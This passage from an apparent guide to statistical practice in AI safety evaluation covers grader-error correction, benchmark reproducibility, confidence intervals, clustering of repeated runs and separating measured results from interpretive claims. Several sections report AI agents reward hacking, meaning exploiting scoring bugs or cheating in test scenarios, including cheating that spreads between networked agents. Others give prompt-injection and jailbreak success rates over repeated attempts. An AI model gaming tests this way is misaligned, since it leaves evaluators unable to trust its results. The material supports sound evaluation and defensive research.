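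The correction is very sensitive to errors in specificity when unsafe answers are rare. In the same example, a specificity of 92% would give an estimated rate of 2.8%, and a specificity of 98% would give 10.3%. If the grader flagged only 4% of all answers, when it is expected to flag 5% of safe answers by mistake, the formula would give an impossible rate of −1.3%. Either the specificity figure is wrong for these answers or chance has produced unusually few flags. The formula also fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% or less, because the grader is then no better than guessing.

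A correction for grader error that is estimated on one model may be wrong for another. A grader may recognise plain refusals and plain compliance but miss answers that warn about fraud and then provide the fraudulent message. Its sensitivity will be lower for a model that often answers this way, so a correction estimated on a different model will make this one look safer than it is. Evaluators should therefore check the grader on a sample of answers from every model they compare.

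The corrected rate is a derived estimate, so the report should print it beside the measured 10%. The report should also give the sensitivity and specificity, the number of answers people read, those readers' qualifications, and how often they disagreed with each other. The correction applies only to the overall rate and doesn't show which flags are wrong.

### Recomputing the published numbers

The last check before publication is to recalculate every number in the report from the run records. Ideally, one script reads the raw records and produces all the tables, and a colleague who didn't write the script runs it on a different computer. This catches copying mistakes, wrong denominators and tables left over from an earlier run.

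Readers can find some mistakes without the records. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* has one in the table that multiplies failure rates by the prevalence of each kind of request. For violence and extremism, the refusal rate is 0.806 and the prevalence is 0.0079, so the result should be 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, but the table has 0.0115. For sexual content, the result should be 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.0090, but the table has 0.0012. Swapping the two prevalence figures gives both published results, so somebody probably swapped two rows in one of the columns. Answers with sexual content are about six times as frequent as violent or extremist ones if the prevalence figures are correct, but violent or extremist answers are nearly ten times as frequent if the published results are correct.

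The labels on reported scores also need checking. The gpt-oss model card describes 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. These are different measures, and the individual experts' scores would show which description is right.

SimpleAudit is a good example of what to store. Gautam and colleagues published its records as ordinary text files, together with their analysis scripts. They state that the records are enough to regenerate all their reported results.

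| Stored for each run | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Names of the tested model, the simulated user and the grader | See whether two scores come from the same set-up |
| Provider settings and sampling settings | Repeat the run under the same conditions |
| Limit on the number of turns | See whether a longer conversation was possible |
| Version of the test scenarios and the scoring instructions | Confirm which test the score belongs to |
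| Full transcript | Read the answer and grade it again |
| Grader's verdict and score | Look for grading errors and recalculate averages |
| Tokens used | Estimate costs and find unusually short runs |

Gautam and colleagues analysed what drives the scores and found that the tested model mattered most, while the choice of simulated user mattered about as much as the choice of grader. For an open-weight model, evaluators should also record the file hashes, the identifier of the planned run and the reason for any failure.

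Recomputing a score can't detect problems already in the records. If the test contains faulty items or the grader misses half the unsafe answers, the script will reproduce the same misleading score.

### Running the benchmark again

Outsiders need a benchmark's code to work before they can collect new answers. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run 31 safety benchmarks on jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements by a model) and prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that redirect a model). All 31 dated from November 2022 to November 2024, so newer ones may be better. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently tested each public repository on a powerful server, with up to four hours for setup and debugging. When their results differed, the team kept the more favourable one.

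Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification, and 16% had flawless installation guides. Another 13% had guides that worked but didn't state which software versions to use, and about 45% had guides with other problems. The benchmarks that ran took about two hours on average to set up and execute. The most common faults were mismatched software versions and scripts that pointed to folders missing from the tester's machine.

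Chu and colleagues report that 39% of repositories ran as supplied, but they calculated their percentages from all 31 benchmarks. Four of these had no public repository, and three more had only data or other materials without code. The 61% that the paper says "require modifications" therefore includes seven benchmarks with no code to modify. Of the 24 benchmarks with code, 12 (50%) ran as supplied, nine ran after changes and three didn't run at all.

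Two people may repair the same fault differently. Many benchmarks use OpenAI's software library to send requests to models, and version 1.0 of that library changed the commands. Six of the 27 public repositories either used the old commands without specifying a version or mixed old and new ones. One tester rewrote the commands according to OpenAI's instructions. The other added code to translate between the versions or altered the library itself. Both approaches worked, but if two papers used different approaches, they would report results for the same benchmark from different code. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the scores would differ, but they cite user reports that different versions of the library can produce different answers to the same prompt.

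Benchmark designers can prevent most of this by specifying every software version and including a short example that should run within minutes. They can also supply a container, which packages the code with the software it needs, but only one of the benchmarks came with one. Evaluators who repair a benchmark should publish their changes line by line.

### Proving that a private test has not changed

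Publishing complete records can be dangerous. The public records of JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, included 1,803 responses to jailbreak attempts when Chu and colleagues examined them. The benchmark's designers had marked 940 as successful, and these included phishing instructions and other harmful material in plain text. The repository had no warning about using this material. Evaluators may therefore keep their items and answers private, as MLCommons does with its jailbreak prompts. But readers then can't tell whether the evaluators dropped some items or changed the scoring rule after seeing the results.

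Evaluators can publish a hash before testing so that a reviewer can later check whether the test materials have changed. They put the items, the answer key and the scoring rule into one file, add a long random string, and publish the file's SHA-256 hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as a public archive. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, and the random string stops anyone from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash. After the evaluation, a trusted reviewer receives the file and calculates its hash again. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed since the first hash was published.

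If evaluators publish one hash for the whole file, a reviewer needs the whole file to check any request in it. Evaluators can instead hash each of the 200 fraud requests separately, each combined with its own random string, and publish all the hashes. If they later reveal request 87 and its string as a sample, any reader can confirm that the request was in the original set, while the other 199 remain secret.

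Neither method shows that the items are good, that the developer had never seen them, or that the evaluators used this file for the published run. Evaluators could also prepare five versions of a test, publish a hash for each in a different place, and later mention only the version with the best result. They should therefore announce in advance which hash belongs to which evaluation. If they later find a faulty item, they can correct it, but they should keep the old hash, publish a new one and give the scores for both versions.

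## Calculating uncertainty and comparing models

In the invented fraud benchmark, the model gave unsafe answers to 36 of 200 requests. The usual margin of error treats those requests as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. If p is the measured rate and n is the number of requests, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an observed rate of 18% on 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval is 0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200), or 12.7% to 23.3%. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with new requests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation and excludes grader error.

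### These items or similar ones

The "true rate" of unsafe answers can mean the rate on a benchmark's fixed set of items or the expected rate on all the items that could have been in the set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in the same way. If a model always fails on the same 36 of 200 fraud requests, its rate on those 200 is 18%, with no uncertainty. Its rate on fraud requests in general is still uncertain, because another 200 might include more of the kind it fails on.

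Two sources of variation affect the score:

variance of the score = B / n + W / (nK)

B is how much the chance of an unsafe answer varies between items. W is how much the model's answers to the same item vary between runs, n is the number of items, and K is the number of runs per item. Only the second term contributes to uncertainty in the unsafe-answer rate on these items, but both terms contribute if the rate is meant to apply to similar items.

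Suppose B and W are equal, at about 0.074 each, and the evaluators run all 200 requests ten times. The margin of error is 1.2 percentage points for these requests and 3.9 points for similar ones. Thousands more runs would shrink the first margin almost to zero, but the second would never fall below 3.8 points unless the evaluators added new requests.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates how able each AI model is and how difficult each question is, then uses both to predict the chance of a correct answer. A simple version looks like this:

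log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (0) and a 38% chance of correctly answering a hard one (2). The method is called "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each model but treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve. A model's generalized accuracy is its predicted chance of a correct answer, averaged over that distribution. CAISI's item response model belongs to the same family.

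The team tried this on 22 frontier models, accessed through APIs, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, but its intervals were narrower. The formula at the start of this section gave intervals that were valid but wider for generalized accuracy, and much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The evidence may therefore show that two models differ on a benchmark's questions without showing that they differ on similar questions.

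The mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions. A report should state these assumptions, and evaluators can check some of them against the data. All three benchmarks in the study measure capabilities, so the study is weaker evidence about refusal tests. A model may fail only a handful of items on a refusal test, which leaves little data for estimating item difficulty.

The method also separates variation between runs from variation between questions. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent across runs on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more across questions. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table task.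 The difficulty estimates can help find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, they correlated only weakly with the question writers' own difficulty labels.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose evaluators give models A and B the same 400 harmful prompts, once each. A gives 48 harmful answers (12%) and B gives 36 (9%). Both models give a harmful answer on 28 of the prompts.

| | B harmful | B safe | Total |
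|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| A safe | 8 | 344 | 352 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

If the evaluators treat the results as two separate samples, they add the variances of the two rates. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 400) = 0.0217

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.2 points, so the 95% interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −1.2 to 7.2. On this calculation, B might be the worse model.

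But the samples aren't separate. Some prompts are hard for both models, and the 28 shared failures reveal nothing about which is safer. The difference comes entirely from the 20 prompts on which only A failed and the eight on which only B failed. The paired standard error uses those two numbers:

√(20 + 8 − (20 − 8)² / 400) / 400 = 0.0131

The margin is now 2.6 points and the interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.6, so the data favour B. An exact test also supports this conclusion, since a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time if the models were equally safe.

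The report should print the interval for the difference between two models, because readers often compare models by checking whether their separate intervals overlap. Here A's interval is 8.8% to 15.2% and B's is 6.2% to 11.8%, so a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the test found no difference. The report should also publish the result for each prompt, or at least the four counts in the middle of the table, because readers can't work out from the totals of 48 and 36 how many prompts are counted in both.

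The result still depends on a few labels. If human readers judged three of the 20 answers on which only A failed to be harmless, the interval would run from −0.2 to 4.7, which includes zero.

### Why repeated runs are not independent

Tests of AI agents often consist of a few elaborate scenarios that evaluators run many times. The results are clustered by scenario, because an agent that cheats in a scenario once is more likely to cheat in it again. A second run of the same scenario therefore provides less information than a run of a new one.

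Let r be the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if the scenario makes no difference to the outcome, and 1 if the agent does the same thing every time. With m runs per scenario, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is:

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The first part is the variance if the runs were independent. The second part is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases that variance. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For 25 scenarios run 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 500 runs are as informative as about 48 independent runs.

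| Scenarios × runs of each | Total runs | Design effect if r = 0.5 | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 25 × 5 | 125 | 3 | 42 |
| 25 × 20 | 500 | 10.5 | 48 |
| 100 × 5 | 500 | 3 | 167 |

Going from five to 20 runs per scenario adds 375 runs but only about as much information as six independent runs. Even an unlimited number of runs of the same 25 scenarios would provide no more information than 50 independent runs.

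Evaluators still need some repeats, because they can't estimate the correlation from one run per scenario. In a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Princeton University researchers ran each task five times and found that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to recommend that evaluators report how much results vary between runs of each task, as well as the average.

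Results from agents that can see each other's work may also not be independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in total. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One network therefore provides far fewer than 256 independent observations. Even if the correlation between its agents were only 0.1, the design effect would be 26.5 and the network would be equivalent to about ten independent agents. A report on a multi-agent test should state what the agents could see and how many separate networks there were.

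### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's setup instead of solving the problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and calculates the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a news article about the launch.

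The tracker's home page gives neither the number of runs nor confidence intervals for these scores. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but doesn't say how many variants there were. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, each worth 0.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8, so at least some scenarios probably had more than one variant.

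Faisal also gives an interval for Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, but doesn't state the confidence level or method. Suppose each scenario had four variants, with 500 runs in total. If the runs were independent, the Wilson method (a standard formula that works better than the simple one at low rates) would give a 95% interval of 2.7% to 6.2%. If the correlation were 0.5, the runs would carry only as much information as 48 independent ones, and the interval would be 1.1% to 13.9%. The reported interval is wider than the first and narrower than the second. Without the number of runs and the method, readers can't tell how much it accounts for clustering.

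The scenarios matter more than the runs for ranking models. Each of the 25 scenarios accounts for four points of the score, so a single scenario in which Gemini 4 Neon always cheated and Opus 5.5 never did would explain the 3.9-point gap between them. The lowest open-weight score, 16.6%, is only two points better than Gemini 4 Hydrogen's 18.6%, and a difference in half the runs of one scenario could account for that. By contrast, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, 62 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models would have to behave differently in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to produce that gap, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

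All the models faced the same scenarios, so a paired comparison is possible. For each scenario, an analyst would subtract one model's cheating rate from the other's, then calculate an interval from the 25 differences. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes free data for each model in each of the 11 test environments. Those data permit a rougher comparison with 11 differences. Results by scenario would be better, and would also show whether an average of 4% comes from constant cheating in one scenario or occasional cheating in many. An operator could keep the first kind of agent away from the task it cheats on, but would have to monitor the second kind everywhere.

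### What zero failures can show

A model that gives no harmful answers in 300 trials has a measured rate of 0%. The simple formula would put the interval at 0% to 0%, as if failure were impossible. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still be reasonably likely. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

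p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Evaluators can approximate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials, provided there were no failures. They would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower it to 0.1%. A 1% failure rate can still cause a lot of harm, because a model that receives a million similar requests would give about 10,000 harmful answers.

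Clustering weakens the claim further. Suppose the 300 trials were 25 scenarios run 12 times each. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the evaluators have only 25 observations, and the upper bound is 11.3%. They can't estimate the correlation between runs from their own data, because a test with no failures has no variation to analyse. They should either borrow a correlation from a similar test in which models did fail, and name that test, or report the bound at both extremes, about 1% if the runs are independent and about 11% if they are perfectly correlated.

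### Attackers who search for failures

The 1% bound applies to prompts drawn at random from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker drops prompts that fail, reworks those that nearly succeed and reuses any that succeed. Suppose an odd phrase makes a model comply every time, but none of the 300 test prompts contains it. The evaluators will observe no failures and their bound will be correct for ordinary prompts, yet anyone who discovers the phrase will succeed whenever they use it. With open weights, nobody can limit how many attempts an attacker makes to find it.

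Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The attempts were correlated, probably because some targets are much harder to break than others. Evaluators therefore can't extrapolate from the single-attempt rate and have to measure success rates for several different numbers of attempts.

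The results also depend on who is attacking. Gray Swan's Arena, where members of the public compete to break models, lists 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 (26%) ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% average therefore doesn't represent the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the most skilled.

News coverage of the tracker shows how easily a success rate over several attempts can be mistaken for a rate per attempt. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Faisal describes the Nemotron result as success in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which would mean that about 14 of the 15 attempts succeeded. If the attacks were independent, 94.3% within 15 attacks would mean that each one had about a 17% chance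 of success. A report should put the number of attempts next to the rate and state whether attackers could learn from earlier failures.

### Multiple comparisons and the best of several runs

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the more comparisons evaluators make, the more likely they are to find a difference that isn't real. Comparing 20 models with one another takes 190 comparisons, and about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ even if all 20 models were equally safe. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The difference between models A and B had a p-value of 3.6%, which is significant at the 5% threshold. But if the evaluators had made five comparisons and published only the most striking one, the threshold should have been 1%, and the difference would not have been significant.

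Readers can't correct for multiple comparisons unless they know how many the evaluators made. Evaluators should disclose every model, benchmark and subset of prompts they compared, including those they left out of the results, and state which comparisons they had planned. Vaid preregistered all 17 of his experiments, recording his plans before collecting the data. Evaluators can do the same for safety tests. They can still report unexpected findings, but should label them as unplanned and check them on new prompts.

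Choosing the best of several runs also biases the reported rate. Suppose repeated runs of the fraud benchmark average 18% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a developer runs it five times and publishes the lowest rate, that rate will be about 16.3% on average, although the model is no safer. The same bias occurs when a developer tests eight equally safe checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest rate, which will average about 15.9%. The developer can remove this bias by testing the chosen checkpoint again, preferably on new items, and publishing the second result.

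In a test of dangerous capabilities, scoring the best of several attempts at each item can be the right measure, because an attacker can also try several times and keep the best answer. The equivalent in a refusal test is to count an item as a failure if any of the answers is harmful. Evaluators should label such scores with the number of attempts, such as "best of five" or "any of five", and also report the average single-attempt score. They should use the same number of attempts for every model they compare.

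## Separating measured results from conclusions

A confidence interval shows how much a score might vary by chance, but not whether the score justifies a conclusion such as "this model is safe to release". That conclusion usually depends on assumptions missing from the results table. Evaluators can make those assumptions easier to find by labelling each important statement as a measured result, a derived estimate or an interpretive claim.

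### Three types of statement

When evaluators reduced the refusals of helper-9B, the invented model from the fraud example, it solved 24 of 50 cybersecurity tasks, or 48%. That is a measured result, because anyone who applies the scoring rule to the run records will get the same number. "It would solve between 34% and 62% of similar tasks" is a derived estimate, a 95% confidence interval calculated by treating the 50 tasks as a random sample of similar ones. "It would be little use to a gang trying to break into a hospital" is an interpretive claim. Two readers can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about this claim. One might think, for example, that skilled criminals could finish attacks that the model only starts.

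A small change of wording can turn a measured result into an interpretive claim. "The model gave safe answers to 164 of the 200 fraud requests" is a measured result. "The model recognised 164 of the requests as fraud" is an interpretive claim because it gives a reason for the safe answers. The model may instead have refused anything that mentioned a bank. Grader mistakes don't change the type of statement. If a grader flags 10% of answers, that rate is a measured result even if half the flags are wrong.

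### Verified scores and bad inferences

Labeling a statement as a measured result or a conclusion doesn't show whether it is right. A measured result may come from a spreadsheet that nobody has checked, and a conclusion may be poorly supported even if three teams have recomputed the score behind it.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) gives an example from its audit of six benchmarks for models that can read images. One benchmark, MSSBench chat, pairs the same request with a safe scene and a dangerous one. For instance, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. The model has to label each scene safe or unsafe.

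Barrios and Barrios classified images as unsafe if their longest side was more than 640 pixels, regardless of what they showed. This rule was 82.3% accurate, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models they tested. It works because the benchmark's designers took the safe photographs from an existing collection and the dangerous ones from the web, where images tended to be larger. Anyone could recompute the 81.8% that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored on this benchmark, but that wouldn't establish whether the model was detecting danger or image size.

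The commercial models probably weren't relying on image size, but it took a new test to find this out. On a corrected set of 88 pairs with matching sizes, the image-size rule fell to 50%, while Muse Spark again scored 81.8%.

Even a model that can identify danger may not warn the user. Barrios and Barrios gave 150 of the pairs to LFM2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. When they asked about safety, it rated the dangerous scene as riskier than the safe one in 92.7% of pairs. When they sent only the user's request and the picture, it mentioned a risk for 24.7% of the dangerous scenes and 26.0% of the safe ones. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from these results that the model can identify which scene is more dangerous, but not that it will warn people.

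### How CAISI arrived at "about 8 months"

In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of the April release of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its headline finding was that the model's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". The evaluation measured only capabilities, so it provides no evidence on whether V4 refuses harmful requests or resists attacks. It is useful here because CAISI published enough detail for readers to follow most of the steps from the scores to the headline finding.

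CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. It ran the model on rented processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To rule out a faulty setup, it also reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. These are the results for V4 and two of the American models:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
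|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% (imputed) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
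| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Estimated capability | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

The GPQA-Diamond check is good evidence that V4 was answering questions properly. It is weaker evidence that V4 was working properly on PortBench and the cybersecurity test, where the model acts as an agent and has to use tools. A fault in tool calls could lower those scores without affecting the GPQA-Diamond score.

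V4's 32% on the cybersecurity test is a derived estimate in a table of measured results, and CAISI marks it with asterisks. CAISI had results for only some of the samples and used a statistical model to fill in the rest. For example, if a model has an ability of 0 and has not attempted three tasks whose difficulties, estimated from other models' results, are −1, 0 and 2, its predicted chances of solving them are 73%, 50% and 12%, so the imputed score for the three is 45%. This assumes that the missing tasks are as hard for this model as for the others. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that gaps in AI test data are often not random, so a method for filling them must account for why they exist. CAISI doesn't state how many of the 285 challenges V4 attempted or why the rest are missing.

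To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory, a method from educational testing. Like the mixed model in NIST AI 800-3, it predicts the chance of success, p, from ability, θ, and difficulty, δ:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success:

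difference in points = 200 × (difference in θ) / ln 3

Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4, so its odds of solving a task are about three times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, Opus should solve it about 75% of the time. GPT-5.5, which is 460 points above V4, should solve it about 93% of the time. Tripling the odds doesn't triple the chance of success. If V4 solves an easier task 90% of the time, Opus should solve it about 96% of the time.

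CAISI plotted each model's estimated capability against its release date. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

### What the eight months assume

The formula gives each model only one ability value, so a model with a higher value should have a better chance of success on every task. But V4 scored one to five points higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, though these differences may be due to chance. Opus led by 14 points in cybersecurity and 17 in abstract reasoning. V4 therefore seems to be level with Opus in some fields and well behind it in others, which one value can't represent.

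*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, stresses that an ability estimated in this way is not the same quantity as accuracy. In more complex versions of the method, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates because some tasks count for more than others. CAISI's version treats all tasks within a benchmark alike, so this doesn't happen if models attempt the same tasks. The result still depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave its five domains equal weight, which puts V4 about 8 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the nine benchmarks in the table. If every benchmark counted equally, mathematics would make up a third of the total instead of a fifth, and the gap would be about 5 points.

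In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated test results under 18,000 sets of conditions. They found that estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or when the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve. They didn't examine CAISI's analysis, and CAISI doesn't name its estimation method, so the study doesn't establish whether the estimates for V4 are affected. CAISI also doesn't explain how it fitted PortBench, which has a continuous score, to a formula for right and wrong answers.

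Outsiders could investigate most of these questions if they had the result for every model on every task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues generally for publishing such data. One analysis it describes, item factor analysis, tests whether a benchmark coherently measures the intended ability or picks up something else, such as question format.

CAISI gives no margin of error for its eight-month estimate, but a rough one is easy to calculate. If GPT-5 was at about V4's level, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 points a month, so V4's margin of 28 points would equal about half a month. The choice of benchmarks makes a much bigger difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 was about as capable as models released two months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that V4 matched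 Opus 4.5, which was about five months older, on its narrow cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In the institute's simulated attacks on whole networks, V4 did worse than the even older Sonnet 4.5.

These results can all be correct. "On CAISI's benchmarks, with CAISI's weighting, V4 performed like a model released eight months earlier" is a derived estimate, while "V4 is eight months behind" is an interpretive claim. The second requires assuming that those benchmarks fairly summarize general capability and that a model's release date is when its developer reached that level, although developers may test a model privately for months before releasing it.

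The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI, as part of the US government, probably has a political agenda. It also objects that an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap between the US and China, whereas CAISI's chart appears to show a widening one. The text of CAISI's evaluation doesn't claim that the gap is widening and puts the typical American lead at roughly eight months, so the disagreement may be smaller than the charts suggest.

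Committing to the benchmarks in advance partly answers the suspicion of bias. It prevents CAISI from choosing them to suit the results, but not from starting with a set that it expects to favour American models. V4 was furthest behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, which CAISI developed itself, and on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks. Because the PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tasks are private, outsiders who download V4 can't repeat these tests, which account for much of the difference between "eight months" and "two months". CAISI said in the evaluation that it would publish a longer account of its method, but there was no sign of that account, or of a reply to the critics, by early December 2026.

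### A record for each claim

Evaluators can make this kind of reconstruction unnecessary by publishing a short record for every important conclusion. The example below covers a claim about the open-weight model Kimi K3 and draws on tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, as described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access |
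| Type | Interpretive claim |
| Supporting results | In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it completed one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average |
| Assumptions | The simulation resembles real networks of this kind, and the successful attempt didn't depend on a fault in the simulation |
| Contrary evidence | Nine attempts fell short. In a separate test of exploit building, Kimi K3 produced no full exploits, while the leading US models did so in 20 of 41 tasks |
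| Who checked it | The two institutes produced the results. Anyone who repeats them should be named here, with the method |
| What would overturn it | The successful attempt turns out to have used a fault in the simulation, or Kimi K3 repeatedly fails on several other weakly defended networks |

The last entry is a suggestion, not the institutes' own condition. One success in ten is enough to support the word "can", provided that the success was genuine, because it shows that an attack is possible. It wouldn't support "Kimi K3 usually succeeds", or even a precise success rate, since the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The claim also needs the qualification "weakly defended" because the simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

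A claim that a model is safe needs stronger evidence than a claim that it is unsafe, because one successful attack can disprove it even after ten have failed. For example, a record for the claim that helper-9B is safe enough for a bank's helpline would list 36 unsafe answers under "contrary evidence" and only a test of whether the model writes scams under "supporting results".

The record is worth the effort only for conclusions that someone might act on. For individual cells in a table, a label and a link to the run records are enough.

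### Qualified claims and conditions for being wrong

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft of NIST AI 800-2 advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond what a benchmark was meant to measure. The draft also advises them to document whether a benchmark measures what they care about directly or only by proxy.

A useful qualification lets readers see when they shouldn't rely on a result. "Performance may vary" is too vague for this, but "helper-9B gave unsafe answers to 18% of 200 fraud requests, with one attempt at each and no changes to the released weights" makes clear that the result doesn't cover repeated attempts or modified versions. The scoring rule may also belong in the sentence. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, although the model produced no full exploits. The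 score probably comes from the milestones it reached on the way to one, which the test also tracks. Without the scoring rule, a reader could think that Kimi K3 built working attacks for a third of the tasks.

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) is more demanding. It asks developers for "falsification" conditions (results that would have overturned their conclusion) and asks whether they registered these before the test. The developer of helper-9B might write, "We would not have called the model low-risk if it had solved more than 20 of the 50 cybersecurity tasks with its refusals reduced." The model solved 24, so the developer would have to drop the claim or explain why the condition was a mistake.

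A condition for withdrawing a claim is informative only if the test could have met it. If the test consists of 50 short exercises, a developer's promise to withdraw a claim "if the model carries out a cyberattack on a national power grid" is meaningless.

### What advance specification adds

Before running each analysis in their audit, Barrios and Barrios wrote a specification that included the question, data, measures and decision rule, and in most cases predictions. They then froze the text and the scripts. If they had to change a specification, they recorded the change before calculating the affected results. Their scripts stop if an output file already exists, so nobody can quietly replace a result by rerunning altered code.

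An appendix lists the predictions that failed, in 30 entries. Several of them affect how much weight a reader should give to the paper's conclusions:

- Barrios and Barrios predicted that neither Claude model they tested would beat the image-size rule by more than two points. Claude Opus 5.5 beat it by 6.1.
- On HoliSafe, another of the benchmarks, they expected at least ten of 14 models to rank danger better from the text of the request alone than with the image. Only seven did.
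- They expected their corrected set of image pairs to contain no clues in the files' metadata. A weak one remained.
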